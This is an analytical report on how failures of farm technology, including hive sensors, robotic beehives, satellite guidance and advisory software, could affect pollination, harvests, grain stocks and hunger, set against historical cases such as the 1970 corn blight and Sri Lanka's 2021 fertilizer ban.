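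Strong colonies also forage for longer each day. Growing Produce's *Pollination Lessons Learned From Inside the Almond Orchard* cites a Californian study in which they started about 45 minutes earlier than weak ones and stopped nearly 40 minutes later. The article also states that ten strong colonies can do more work than 15 weak ones. Each strong colony would then have to do over 50% more work than a weak one, but 85 extra minutes adds only about a quarter to a six-hour flying day. The rest would have to come from sending out more bees, which is plausible. The extra minutes at the end of the day probably add little pollination, since almond flowers release most of their pollen by early afternoon.

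### Are fewer hives arriving?

The state estimates that 1.90 million colonies entered California in the 2025/26 season, up from 1.79 million the year before. But *2026 Honey Bee Update* (Beekman, 2026) describes a gradual decline over five years, using counts from the same border stations. Beekman, a board member of the California State Beekeepers Association, published it on 5 February, more than five weeks before the season's count closed. A five-year decline can also include a year of increase, especially after a disastrous year.

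The increase is uncertain. The state estimates the number of hives by counting trucks and multiplying by 411, the historical average per load. If the average load had dropped by 6%, to about 387 hives, the extra trucks would have brought no extra hives. Truck counts also don't measure how many frames of bees each hive held.

A federal survey, USDA NASS's *Honey Bee Colonies* (2026), gives lower figures. It reports that California had at most 1.25 million colonies in the first quarter of 2026, including arrivals, and 1.26 million a year earlier. Its quarterly figures imply that only about 755,000 colonies moved into the state between October and March. If so, each truck carried fewer than 170 hives, and the almonds had less than one hive an acre. The state's estimate is more believable. Added to the 520,000 colonies already in California in October, it gives about 1.7 hives an acre.

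National counts also show different trends. USDA NASS found 2.81 million colonies on 1 January 2026, 6% more than a year before. But Giacobino, Steinhauer and colleagues cite a separate federal count of honey-producing colonies in *Preliminary Results from the 2025-2026 US Beekeeping Survey*. That count fell to 2.41 million in 2025, the lowest since 2008. The most likely explanation is that numbers partly recovered in 2026 after a very bad year. Even so, the country has barely enough colonies to pollinate its almonds.

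### Sensors that count frames

An inspector can open only a sample of hives, so several companies offer to measure all of them electronically. BeeHero puts sensors inside hives to estimate how many frames of bees each contains and how active the bees are. In AgNet West's *Bees Are Gold*, its marketing manager said the company then sets the number of hives for each orchard according to the trees' age, spacing and variety. Its founder told RFD-TV's *Precision Pollination* that the company matches specific hives to specific acres and charges for "frames of bees per acre" instead of hives.

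This is a sensible service to sell because a grower who pays per hive may get a weak colony. But neither account gives the sensors' margin of error, and even a small error would matter. If the program counted eight frames wherever there were seven, every orchard would get 14 frames an acre instead of 16, and all the company's customers would be short in the same season. Growers could catch this cheaply by opening a few dozen hives and comparing their own counts with the program's.

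Pollination makes up nearly 20% of an almond grower's operating costs, according to Growing Produce, so growers are under strong pressure to rent fewer hives. A program set to find the cheapest number of hives for an average February would leave none spare for a cold, wet one.

### Robotic hives

Beewise, a company with offices in California and Israel, sells pollination services and makes the best-known robotic hive. Its BeeHome is a solar-powered metal cabinet that holds up to eight colonies. A robotic arm moves the frames past a camera, and software checks the images for disease and for varroa, a parasitic mite that spreads viruses between bees. The machine kills the mites by heating the comb where young bees develop. The beekeeper can use a phone to check the colonies and start treatments.

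Bloomberg Law's *Robotic Beehives Support California Almond Crop Worth Billions* (June 2025) reported that roughly 300,000 BeeHomes were in use across the United States. At eight colonies each, they would have held 2.4 million colonies, nearly all the managed honeybee colonies in the country. The Robot Report listed 1,240 in operation and said that Beewise pollinated more than 300,000 acres a year, so the Bloomberg Law figure is probably the number of acres, misreported as the number of machines.

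Beewise's *Impact Report 2025* lists 1,925 BeeHomes, enough for 15,400 colonies, or about 0.5% of the US total. The company says it places 350,000 hives a year. It may count some more than once if they move between crops, but most must be ordinary wooden boxes.

Beewise claims that its machines reduce colony losses by 70%, based on its own research, and that they saved 5,993 colonies in 2025. The second figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying 15,400 colonies by a national loss rate of 55.6% and then by 70%. That loss rate is for April 2024 to April 2025, and the following year's rate of 39.9% would give about 4,300. The company also says it saved 656 colonies during the almond season, which is 40/365 of the annual figure and so assumes that colonies die at the same rate all year.

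Two trials offer better evidence, although Beewise published both results. The first, summarised in Beewise's *BeeHomes Delivered 40% More Bee Activity During 2024 Almond Pollination*, compared 224 colonies in 28 BeeHomes with 224 in standard hives. Company researchers, overseen by Elina Niño of the University of California, Davis, counted bees at the entrances three times a day for a week. They recorded 59.3 bees a minute at the BeeHomes and 42.2 at the standard hives. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and better insulation could explain it, since the air averaged only 55°F. But the trial covered only one grower and one week, and it is unclear from the summary whether the two groups started with equally strong colonies. The researchers also measured traffic at the hive, and a 40% increase in traffic may not raise the nut harvest by as much.

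In the other trial, Skyler Demi of Auburn University followed infested colonies for two months, comparing heat treatment with a chemical called VarroxSan and with no treatment. Beewise reports that heat stopped the mites from spreading without harming the colonies, though its chart seems to mark a significant difference between the groups at only one of three monthly counts. The result is encouraging for a method that uses no chemicals, but it is much weaker than the company's claim, reported in AgNavigator's *AI for bees* (2025), that its heat chamber eliminates 99% of varroa.

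Beewise also places a few BeeHomes among wooden hives and uses their data to judge the whole orchard. This could mislead growers, because Beewise says bees in BeeHomes fly more in cold weather. If so, the BeeHome readings would overstate how much bees in the wooden hives fly in those conditions. Mite counts would also be unrepresentative if the sampled colonies get heat treatment and their neighbours do not.

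### The losses of 2024–25

American beekeepers lost 55.6% of their colonies between April 2024 and April 2025, the highest rate on record, according to Auburn University (2025). They had lost 55.1% the year before. The rate fell to 39.9% in 2025–26 (Auburn University (2026)), slightly below the 15-year average of 42.3%. This latest figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.1% to 53.1%, because the survey covered about 13% of the country's honey-producing colonies.

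The number of colonies can hold steady at a loss rate of 40% because beekeepers replace dead colonies by buying bees or by splitting a strong colony in two. The rate counts new colonies among those at risk, so a beekeeper who starts with 100 colonies and has a loss rate of 39.9% must add about 66 during the year to end with 100. At 55.6%, the number rises to 125. Altschuler, Goodrich and Janzen (2026), in *The High Cost of Honey Bee Colony Losses*, estimate that adding and renovating colonies cost beekeepers $161 million in 2024, or 27% of their revenue.

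Another survey, by the non-profit Project Apis m., covered about 68% of the country's colonies and found even higher losses (Regeneration International's *U.S. Honeybee Deaths Reach Record High*, 2025). Commercial beekeepers lost an average of 62% of their colonies between June 2024 and March 2025, and the national total was 1.6 million colonies (Honey Bee Health Coalition's *New Data Confirm Catastrophic Honey Bee Colony Losses*). FreshFruitPortal's *Virus from parasitic mites are behind U.S. honey bee colony decline* (2025) puts the losses at 1.7 million colonies and $600 million. At the government's disaster-aid rate of $129 per colony, 1.7 million colonies are worth about $220 million. The $600 million presumably includes lost income, and it roughly equals beekeepers' total earnings in 2024.

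The federal survey does not show this disaster. USDA NASS recorded fewer colonies lost in January to March 2025 (328,500) than in the same months of 2026 (454,890), while the beekeepers' surveys show the opposite. Some of the 2024–25 deaths came before January, but that probably can't explain the whole difference. Beekeepers with heavy losses may have been more likely to answer the Project Apis m. survey, but even if those who did not answer had lost only 30% of their colonies, the average loss would still have been above 50%.

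Enough hives reached California for the 2025 bloom to avoid a collapse in supply. The number of trucks carrying them was only 6% lower than in 2026, a better year. But some of the hives may have been weak, and UC ANR describes growers who paid more or could find no colonies. Growing Produce reports that farmers could not take full advantage of the bloom, but does not estimate how many almonds they lost.

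### Mites, viruses and one chemical

Lamas, Rinkevich and colleagues investigated the deaths for the US Department of Agriculture in *Viruses and vectors tied to honey bee colony losses*. They took samples in early 2025, while many colonies were still collapsing. Shaking and dying bees had unusually high levels of deformed wing virus and acute bee paralysis virus, both of which varroa mites can carry. The mites also had a genetic marker for resistance to amitraz, the main chemical beekeepers use against them.

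The evidence that mites caused the colony deaths is strong but incomplete. The mite samples came from only six commercial operations. UC ANR notes that every mite had the resistance marker, including those from colonies that survived, so resistance alone can't explain which colonies died. WSU Extension's *Emergence of Amitraz-Resistant Varroa* reports that the average share of resistant mites across the country rose from less than 20% in 2019 to nearly 50% in 2025, so the six operations were not typical. Poor nutrition may also have weakened the bees, since Beekman reports a large loss of good foraging land.

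Beekeepers in different states used different trucks, queens and feed, but many relied on the same chemical, amitraz, much as several brands of correction signal relied on the same satellite. Repeated use favoured mites that could survive it, just as repeated pesticide use favours resistant crop pests. Unlike a sudden satellite failure, resistance spread gradually, and laboratories could detect it for years before the collapse.

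Beekeepers also rely on shared laboratories. In 2025, funding cuts and layoffs kept the US agriculture department from finishing its research quickly, and it had to send pesticide tests to Cornell University, according to EHN's *Trump budget cuts leave U.S. honeybees at risk after historic die-off*. The department now plans to close the Maryland research centre that houses the country's main bee-disease laboratory (Resilience, *Shutting down federal bee labs threatens bees*, 2026).

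### Why the sensors gave no warning

Beekman writes that "even with new monitoring technologies, no one predicted" the scale of the losses. This is one industry leader's observation, not a test of any particular sensor, but it fits with how the news emerged, through beekeepers opening hives and finding dead bees. Auburn University's Geoff Williams said that researchers expected the record because commercial beekeepers had been reporting heavy losses since early in the year.

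A sensor can detect a weakening colony, but to predict national losses, a company would need sensors in a representative sample of hives and records from earlier winters that resembled this one. Those records may not have existed, because mite resistance was more common than before. Sensor companies could test their predictions fairly by publishing forecasts each October and comparing them with the number of colonies still alive in February.

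A warning in August gives a beekeeper time to treat the mites before the colony raises the bees that must live through winter. By December, the beekeeper can do little except look for replacement bees and tell growers to expect fewer hives. But a beekeeper warned in August 2024 might well have used amitraz and killed few mites, and better software could not have supplied the effective treatment that was missing.

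For now, the main weakness of managed pollination is biological. If all 1,925 BeeHomes had failed and killed every colony inside, the country would have lost 15,400 colonies, about 1% of the number that died in the 2024–25 disaster. Heat treatment could make beekeeping safer by killing mites that amitraz can't. Software would become a greater risk if most orchards relied on a few sensor programs to set their number of hives, or if beekeepers lost the staff who know how to inspect a colony.

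### When the supplier doesn't pay

A technology company can also harm beekeepers by paying them late, even when its machines work. *U.S. beekeepers grapple with delayed pay from AI hive company* (Shaw, 2026) reported in late September that beekeepers across the country were waiting for hundreds of thousands of dollars from Beewise for pollination work they had done in March. Colorado Mountain Honey, in Silt, was having one of its tightest years financially, largely because of the delay. There seems to be no public report since then that Beewise has paid.

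Fifteen months earlier, AgNavigator had described Beewise as close to profitability after it raised $50 million. Most of the hives Beewise places are probably wooden, so its debts can affect many beekeepers who have never used a BeeHome.

Late payment can also weaken the next season's bees. Altschuler and colleagues put the cost of feed at more than $20 a colony in 2025 and varroa treatment at $9.22. A business with 2,000 colonies would need about $58,000 for both, much of it before winter. If it skipped a treatment because a customer had not paid, the damage might not show until January. The report contains no evidence that this has happened, but beekeepers who borrow to avoid skipping treatment still bear the cost of the loan.

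Before Beewise got into difficulty, another bee-technology company, The Bee Corp. of Indianapolis, dissolved in May 2024 after eight years, and its technology went to the U.S. Department of Agriculture (Indiana Public Media's *The Bee Corp. dissolves, tech transferred to USDA* (2024)). The company settled its debts, but growers who depended on it still had to find another service.

### Pollinating by machine

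A few companies pollinate crops without relying on bees. The Israeli firm BloomX makes machines that apply pollen to avocado flowers, and others that shake pollen loose from blueberry flowers by copying a bee's vibrations. Software chooses when to pollinate based on the weather and the state of the flowers. The Jerusalem Post's *BloomX* reports the chief executive's claim that yields increase by up to 25%, depending on the region and growing practices, but it mentions no independent trial.

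Drones can do similar work. AgFunderNews' *Polybee raises $4.3m to automate yield forecasting and pollination* describes a Singapore company that plans to expand fivefold in 2026, to more than 4,000 acres. Some of its drones forecast yields instead of pollinating, but even if all of them pollinated, that acreage would equal about 0.3% of California's almond area.

Pollination machines are a useful supplement to bees because they can work in weather that keeps bees in their hives. They would be a poor emergency replacement for 1.6 million colonies, because no factory could build enough between January and the February bloom. A program that timed pollination for a whole district could also pick the wrong day for every orchard, whereas bees visit flowers whenever the weather allows.

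### Which foods need pollinators

Almonds, apples, blueberries, melons, pumpkins and cocoa depend heavily on animals to carry their pollen. Tomatoes, soybeans and sunflowers produce some crop without animal pollinators but often yield more with them. Wheat, rice and maize don't need animal pollinators because they pollinate themselves or rely on the wind.

Beewise says that bees pollinate 75% of the crops the world consumes. The figure resembles a finding in *Importance of pollinators in changing landscapes for world crops* (Klein and colleagues, 2007) that 87 of 115 leading food crops benefit from animal pollination. That is a count of crop types, and the animals include flies, birds and wild bees. By weight, those crops supply about 35% of the world's food production, and most would still produce part of their harvest without pollinators.

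The direct loss of output would therefore be much smaller than 75%. Aizen and colleagues (2009), in *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?*, estimated that world crop production would fall by 3 to 8% if animal pollination stopped. According to UC Davis, US crops that require pollination are worth more than $20 billion a year, but that is the value of the whole harvest, and only part of it would be lost.

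The effect on nutrition would be worse than the lost tonnage suggests, because fruit, vegetables and nuts provide many of the vitamins that grain lacks. Smith and colleagues (2015), writing in *The Lancet*, modelled a world without pollinators. In their model, supplies of fruit fell by 23%, vegetables by 16%, and nuts and seeds by 22%. About 71 million people in poorer countries became newly deficient in vitamin A, and the change in diet caused 1.4 million extra deaths a year, mostly from conditions such as heart disease that are more common when people eat less of these foods.

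These estimates are for the permanent loss of all pollinators, including wild ones. A bad winter for American honeybees would do far less damage, and much of it would be to the almond crop, which few people depend on for survival.

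## From lost harvests to hunger

Wheat, maize and rice supply far more of the world's calories than almonds do, so the risk of hunger depends mostly on those three grains. Farm software would have to fail on an enormous scale to leave the world short of grain. A smaller failure could cause hunger if it reduced harvests in a poor country that can't pay for imports, or if it led large exporters to stop selling abroad.

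### From the field to the plate

The share of its harvest that a country loses is the share of land affected multiplied by the share of yield lost there. If a fault affects 40% of a country's maize and cuts yields there by a tenth, the harvest falls by 4%. Farmers can often make up part of this loss. When it is too late to plant maize, they can still plant soybeans. Farmers in Argentina and Brazil sow maize while Americans are harvesting theirs, so they can respond to higher prices within about six months.

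Stocks and imports can cover some of the remaining shortfall. If they don't cover it all, prices rise until people, livestock farmers and biofuel makers use less. *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) estimates how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Its results imply that a lasting loss of 1% of the world's staple calories would raise prices by 6 or 7%. A loss in a single year should raise them less, because traders can sell from stocks.

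When harvests fail, some of the grain fed to animals could feed people instead. *World Food Situation* (2026), by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), forecasts that animals will eat 6.5 million tonnes less grain in 2026/27, a fall of 0.6%. That implies they eat about 1.1 billion tonnes a year, more than a third of all the grain the world uses. But this grain reaches hungry people only if they, or someone helping them, can outbid livestock farmers.

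Suppose a poor family spends 30% of its income on rice and a rich one spends 1%. If the price rises by half, the poor family must spend another 15% of its income to buy the same amount, and the rich family another 0.5%. The poor family will probably give up vegetables, eggs and school fees before it eats less rice, so malnutrition can rise while the country still has enough calories.

### Where the grain is

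FAO's November forecast implies that the world will have roughly 970 million tonnes of cereals in store when the 2026/27 seasons end, enough for nearly four months. FAO expects stocks to grow by 1.8% even though the 2026 harvest is smaller than the last one. On 4 December, it put that harvest at 3 billion tonnes, which is 1.7%, or about 50 million tonnes, below the 2025 record.

China holds nearly half of the grain. These are forecasts for the end of the 2026/27 seasons, from AMIS's *Market Monitor September 2026* (2026), a bulletin on crop markets by ten international organisations:

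| Crop | World stocks (million tonnes) | Outside China (million tonnes) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 350 | 193 | 45% |
| Maize | 315 | 158 | 50% |
| Rice | 215 | 111 | 49% |

China is unlikely to supply other countries in an emergency, since it still imports wheat and maize. FAO estimates that the rest of the world has about 460 million tonnes of the three crops, or less than 12 weeks' use. This figure is uncertain, and the US Department of Agriculture's estimate, which AMIS prints beside it, is about 355 million tonnes. The estimates differ partly because of their methods, but the gap of more than 100 million tonnes is far larger than any loss from the software failures considered below.

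Some of the grain is also hard to export, so a record world stock may do little for importers in places such as North Africa. FAO (2026) attributes much of the growth in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where disruption in the Black Sea is holding back exports. *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record* (Good, 2026) reports forecasts that Ukraine's wheat stocks will rise by 151% in a year, to 13.1 million tonnes, and that Russia's will be the highest since 2001.

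Rice is the most worrying of the three. FAO expects the 2026 harvest to fall by 2.5%, to 552 million tonnes, which is less than people will use. Only about 11% of the world's rice is traded internationally, so a modest change in what exporters sell can have a large effect on importers. Rice prices rose 4.8% in November 2026, while cereal prices overall fell 2.8%.

AMIS judged in its *Market Monitor February 2026* (2026) that the food system could absorb moderate shocks. Then the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted fuel and fertilizer supplies. By June, AMIS was warning in the same bulletin that high freight costs and disrupted routes left the system open to "disproportionately large impacts from new shocks", according to Food Security Portal (2026). The same software failure could therefore do more harm in one year than in another.

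### The corn blight of 1970

The closest historical match to a fault that many farms share is southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. To produce hybrid maize seed, companies have to stop one parent plant from pollinating itself, which once meant pulling off its tassels by hand. In the 1960s they switched to a line called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produces no working pollen. By 1970 it was in 85 to 90% of American maize, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. The line was unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the blight fungus, so farmers who chose different hybrids could still plant the same weakness.

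In 1970, the southern corn leaf blight fungus spread through the south-eastern US states between February and June, then blew north on moist winds and reached Minnesota by late August. Forecasters had expected a corn harvest of 4.8 billion bushels, but it was about 700 million bushels (18 million tonnes), or 15%, smaller. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates the loss at 16%, worth about $8 billion today.

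Drought caused part of that loss, but it also limited the blight in the western Corn Belt, because the fungus needs warm, damp weather. County records in *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) show yields far below expectation in the south-east but stable or higher in the north and west. Nearly nine-tenths of the crop was susceptible to the blight, yet the country still harvested about 85% of what it expected. Estimates of the damage from a shared software fault should likewise not assume that every exposed farm loses its crop.

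In 1971 the United States had record maize yields. Farmers in the areas hit hardest had planted more resistant seed, which seed companies could still produce. But Bauer thinks the weather mattered most. A warm, dry spring allowed early planting, and a cool, dry midsummer held back the fungus, which was still present at slight or mild levels on about 55% of the Corn Belt's maize. The recovery might have been much weaker in a warmer, wetter summer.

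The blight did not cause a famine. Most American maize fed livestock, and the country could afford to pay more for feed or import other food.

### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

On 6 May 2021 Sri Lanka's government abruptly banned imports of chemical fertilizer, pesticides and other farm chemicals. It said it wanted to move the country to organic farming, but the more urgent reason was to save foreign currency. Fertilizer imports cost $400 million a year. In August, Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu (2021) warned in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* that the ban would probably reduce yields and increase spending on imported food.

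Within four months of Sri Lanka's ban on fertilizer imports, those imports had fallen by more than 99%. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) uses satellite images and weather data and finds that rice yields fell 32%, while the area under rice did not change. Official figures give a 36% fall for the main season, according to The Morning. The newspaper also describes a survey in 11 districts where 62% of farmers reported losing more than half their yield. The official figures cover more farms than the survey and include every rice-growing district, so a national loss of about a third is the better estimate.

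The government lifted the ban in November 2021, too late to save the season. Farmers sow the main rice crop from September and harvest it by March, and many got fertilizer late or not at all. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* considered several scenarios and found none in which the country's supply of organic fertilizer could have replaced chemical fertilizer.

Sri Lanka normally grows nearly all its own rice. Global Press Journal reports that the country imported 15,770 tonnes in 2020 and 147,091 tonnes in 2021, with more than 90% of the 2021 imports coming in November and December.

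The effect on prices is harder to separate from the country's other troubles. Scoop's *Failed Organic Drive Further Derails Sri Lanka’s Shaky Economy* reports that rice, vegetables and other staples had doubled in price by November 2021. That was months before the main harvest, so the missing rice can't have been the direct cause. Traders may have held back grain because they expected a poor crop, but the country was also running out of foreign currency. Covid had kept tourists away for two years, and by December the country's reserves had fallen to about $3.1 billion, according to S&P Global.

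In early 2022 the rupee then fell from about 200 to the dollar to about 360, enough by itself to raise the local price of an imported good by 80%. Food inflation passed 90% that year, and the World Food Programme estimated that some 6 million people, over a quarter of the population, lacked secure access to food. Most of them would probably have been in difficulty even without the fertilizer ban, but the ban made things worse by forcing the country to import rice just as it ran out of dollars.

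Ghose and colleagues used an economic model to isolate the ban's effect, and estimated a loss equal to 1.5% of income on average and 4 to 8% for farmers. These estimates may understate losses in the worst season, because they fitted the model to the rise in fertilizer prices between 2019 and 2022. In the model, fertilizer use halves and no crop loses more than about 14% of its yield, less than half the fall they measured in rice. The model also suggests that the ban defeated its own purpose, because Sri Lanka saved $11.5 million on fertilizer imports but lost $137.7 million in agricultural exports.

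The blight destroyed many times more grain than Sri Lanka lost, but Sri Lankans suffered more because their country was poorer and already in crisis.

### When exporters stop selling

Governments can turn a small shortage into a serious one. In 2007, after disappointing wheat harvests, India restricted rice exports to keep more grain at home. Vietnam and other exporters followed. Importers, especially the Philippines, rushed to buy what was left, which pushed prices higher and gave the remaining exporters another reason to limit sales. The world price of rice roughly tripled between late 2007 and spring 2008, although the global rice harvest had not failed.

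Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that about 45% of the rise in rice prices and 30% of the rise in wheat prices came from governments trying to protect their own consumers by restricting exports or cutting import taxes. Each government could reasonably claim to be protecting its people, but together they raised food prices for everyone who relied on the world market.

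India now supplies around 40% of the world's rice exports. If it stopped exporting, importers would lose about 25 million tonnes, which is less than 5% of the rice the world eats. Some of the rice kept in India would lower prices there, so poor Indians might eat better while poor people in West Africa ate worse.

### Three software failures

The following scenarios use round numbers and assume that no country bans exports. The price effects are upper estimates because they apply the 6 or 7% rise from Roberts and Schlenker to each crop separately, although buyers can often switch from one grain to another.

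Suppose satellite guidance fails across the United States for two days during a good planting week, when farmers would normally sow a quarter of the maize crop. They would normally plant about 6.5 million acres in those two days. If 70% of that work stops and the rest continues by hand or with mechanical markers, farmers fall behind by 4.5 million acres. As in the study of the Gannon storm, the last acres planted lose 4% of their yield if good weather returns within a week and 24% if rain extends the delay to three weeks. At 180 bushels an acre, the loss is between 0.8 and 5 million tonnes, or at most 1.3% of the American crop.

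That is less than half the highest estimate for the four-hour Gannon outage, an estimate that was hard to reconcile with planting records. Griffin and colleagues also cite a 2019 estimate that losing satellite positioning during maize planting would cost $8.5 billion. At $4 a bushel, that is about 54 million tonnes, or 14% of the crop, close to the loss in 1970. A loss that large is believable only if the outage lasted for much of the planting season.

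Suppose that for one season a national advisory service recommends half the best nitrogen rate, 60% of farmers follow it, and their yields fall by 12%, as in the earlier invented maize example. The harvest then falls by about 7%. A small country that grows 5 million tonnes of grain would be short by 360,000 tonnes, which would cost about $144 million to import at $400 a tonne. A government with healthy reserves could buy that much in a few weeks, but one in Sri Lanka's position might have to choose between food, fuel and medicine.

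If the same thing happened in India, which grows about 150 million tonnes of rice, the loss would be nearly 11 million tonnes. That is more than a sixth of world rice trade, and losing it might well lead India to restrict exports.

A 7% loss is probably too high an estimate for most such mistakes. Crops short of nitrogen turn pale, and farmers who notice early can apply more. Sri Lanka's farmers could hardly buy any fertilizer, so their loss of a third is better treated as an upper limit. The oil and fertilizer shock of 2026 gives another comparison. An OECD model described in AMIS's *Market Monitor July 2026* (2026) assumes that oil rises to $115 a barrel and farmers use less fertilizer because it costs more. In the model, cereal output falls by about 5% in South Africa, 3% in Türkiye and 2% in India. Average crop and livestock prices rise by 4.5% in the first year and 8.3% in the second.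 The effect is delayed partly because many farmers had already bought fertilizer for the first season.

Suppose shared spraying advice makes fungi resistant to a group of fungicides that protects half of the European Union's wheat. Fields that depend on these fungicides lose 10% of their yield for three years, until farmers switch to other chemicals and more disease-resistant wheat varieties. With a normal crop of about 130 million tonnes, the loss is 6.5 million tonnes a year. The three-year total is nearly 20 million tonnes, about a tenth of the wheat stored outside China. The 10% is a guess, and the true figure would depend on the disease, the weather and how many other products still worked.

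| Failure | Grain lost (million tonnes) | Highest likely rise in the world price of that grain | Where it could cause hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days without guidance, US maize | 0.8–5 | 2.5% | Nowhere by itself |
| Wrong nitrogen advice, small importing country | 0.36 | Under 0.5% | In that country, if it can't pay for imports |
| Wrong nitrogen advice, Indian rice | 11 | 13% | Among poor people in rice-importing countries, and India's poorest farmers |
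| Fungicide resistance, EU wheat | 6.5 a year | 5% | Nowhere by itself, but it would worsen other shortages |

Wrong advice in a large rice-exporting country is the most dangerous of these, mainly because of how its government might react. A 13% price rise would cost a family that spends 30% of its income on rice another 4% of that income. If exporters reacted as they did in 2007, the price could rise several times as much.

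Losing a pesticide could also cause hunger without affecting the world market. A household that eats the maize it grows loses nearly eight weeks of food if pesticide-resistant caterpillars destroy 15% of the crop. Many of the world's poorest farmers use little or no pesticide, which limits how many could be harmed this way. National harvest figures would give poor warning of hunger among those who do depend on one cheap product, because the loss may be too small to appear in the totals.

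Cheap food on the world market would not help such a household much either, because the failed crop may have been its income as well as its food. The household would need cash, food aid or work.

Bad timing could make any of these failures worse. The 2026 season already has a strong El Niño, expensive fertilizer and blocked wheat exports. A software failure that removed 5 million tonnes of grain would normally be easy to absorb, but it could matter more when importers were already nervous and governments were inclined to restrict exports.

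### Losing electricity and industry

Some writers on AI risk consider a far larger disaster, in which an attack shuts down the power grid for a long time. *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026), an opinion article in Økologisk Nu by Joshua Pearce of Western University in Canada, describes how farming would fail. Pigs and poultry in closed barns could start dying within hours in hot weather. Tractors would stop within days or weeks because fuel pumps need electricity. Milk, meat and vegetables would spoil, and damp grain would go mouldy without dryers. By the next season, farmers would have no new synthetic nitrogen, and Pearce expects yields to fall by 30 to 50% as the soil is depleted.

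Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled a worldwide loss of industry in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. In their model, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticide. Once these ran out, yields fell by 35 to 48%. Sri Lanka's rice yields fell by about a third after the country banned imports of fertilizer and pesticides, which makes losses of this size believable.

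If all cereal yields fell by 35 to 48%, the world would lose 1 to 1.4 billion tonnes of grain a year, about a hundred times the loss in the Indian rice scenario. All the world's grain stocks would cover that loss for only 8 to 11 months, and without power and fuel much of the grain could not reach the people who needed it. Pearce argues that people could still survive by eating the grain now fed to animals or made into fuel and alcohol, planting more legumes, and producing food in unusual ways, such as growing edible microbes on natural gas.

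A failure of farm software differs from a long loss of electricity because almost everything else still works. A farmer who loses satellite guidance still has diesel and can steer by hand. A country that followed bad fertilizer advice can buy grain from one that didn't, and trucks and ships can deliver it. A long loss of electricity would disable those alternatives too, even if no farm had ever used a satellite receiver or a prescription map. Making tractors work offline would help little in that case, because they would soon run out of fuel.

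## Which protective measures the evidence supports

When farm software fails, most other things on the farm still work, so a useful protection lets the farmer switch to them before the season passes. The best-tested protections are agronomic, such as refuges for susceptible insects and longer crop rotations, and would be worth having even if farms used no software. Past outages provide some evidence for backups to satellite guidance, but nobody seems to have published a proper trial of them. The newest laws on repair, security and machine data have no measured effect yet.

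A measure counts as tested if it worked when fields, colonies or farms with it were compared with those without it. It counts as supported if the evidence for it comes from an outage, a model or another industry's experience. Measures with neither kind of evidence are proposals.

### Keeping pesticides effective

The evidence for refuges comes from Bt cotton and maize, which carry bacterial genes for proteins that kill certain caterpillars. A refuge is an area of the same crop without these genes, where susceptible insects survive. They mate with the few resistant ones, and most of the offspring die on the Bt crop if an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive there.

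*Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm in the United States, China, and India* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) compares three countries fighting the same cotton caterpillar. The pest stayed susceptible to Bt cotton in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges of non-Bt cotton, but became resistant in India, where most farmers did not. *Hybridizing transgenic Bt cotton with non-Bt cotton counters resistance in pink bollworm* (Wan and colleagues, 2017) describes how Chinese farmers created a refuge by accident when they began sowing second-generation hybrid seed, a quarter of which lacked the Bt gene. Over 11 years at 17 sites, resistance rose at first, then fell after this seed became common.

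None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, but the results from the three countries are consistent with each other and with the theory. The farmer who plants a refuge bears the loss, while neighbours get much of the benefit. If the refuge takes up a fifth of the land and caterpillars eat a tenth of the crop there, the farm loses 2% of its harvest. A refuge also does little to slow resistance when a single copy of the resistance gene is enough to protect the insect. Software could distribute refuges fairly across a district, but this is only a proposal.

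The evidence for rotating pesticides is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (Evans et al., 2016) compared the spraying records of 105 Illinois grain farms with tests for resistant waterhemp. Resistance was more common where farmers changed herbicides from year to year, and less common where they mixed herbicides that kill in different ways. In a mixture, a weed that survives one herbicide will probably die from the other, but in a rotation it can set seed before the farmer switches. Some farmers may have started rotating because they already had resistant weeds, which would make rotation look worse than it is.

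*The factors driving evolved herbicide resistance at a national scale* (Hicks and colleagues, 2018) found that herbicide resistance in black-grass, a weed of wheat, depended mainly on how often farmers in England had sprayed. Other techniques made no clear difference. *The costs of human-induced evolution in an agricultural system* (Varah and colleagues, 2020) estimates that resistant black-grass reduces England's wheat production by 0.8 million tonnes a year, about 6% of a normal harvest.

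Pest software is therefore safest when it recommends fewer sprays, as good decision tools already do. Mixing two herbicides is a reasonable second choice, though it costs more per spray and stops working once weeds resist both.

### A wider mix of crops

Most Iowa farmers alternate maize and soybeans. *Increasing Cropping System Diversity Balances Productivity, Profitability and Environmental Health* (Davis et al., 2012) compared this two-year rotation with three- and four-year rotations that added small grains, clover and alfalfa. From 2003 to 2011, the longer rotations needed far less herbicide and nitrogen fertilizer, yielded at least as much and earned similar profits. Farmers who rely less on bought nitrogen also stand to lose less when software prescribes the wrong amount.

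Bowles and colleagues (2020) pooled 11 long-term crop-rotation experiments in *Long-Term Evidence Shows that Crop-Rotation Diversification Increases Agricultural Resilience*. Maize yields averaged 28% higher in the more diverse rotations, and droughts did less damage.

Mixing varieties of a single crop can also reduce disease. In Yunnan, China, thousands of farmers planted rows of disease-prone rice between rows of a resistant hybrid. Zhu and colleagues (*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, 2000) found that the disease-prone rice had 94% less severe rice blast and an 89% higher yield than when it was grown alone.

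The country-level evidence for crop diversity is a correlation. In *National food production stabilized by crop diversity*, Renard and Tilman (2019) studied 91 countries over 50 years and found that total harvests were steadier where farmers grew a more diverse mix of crops.

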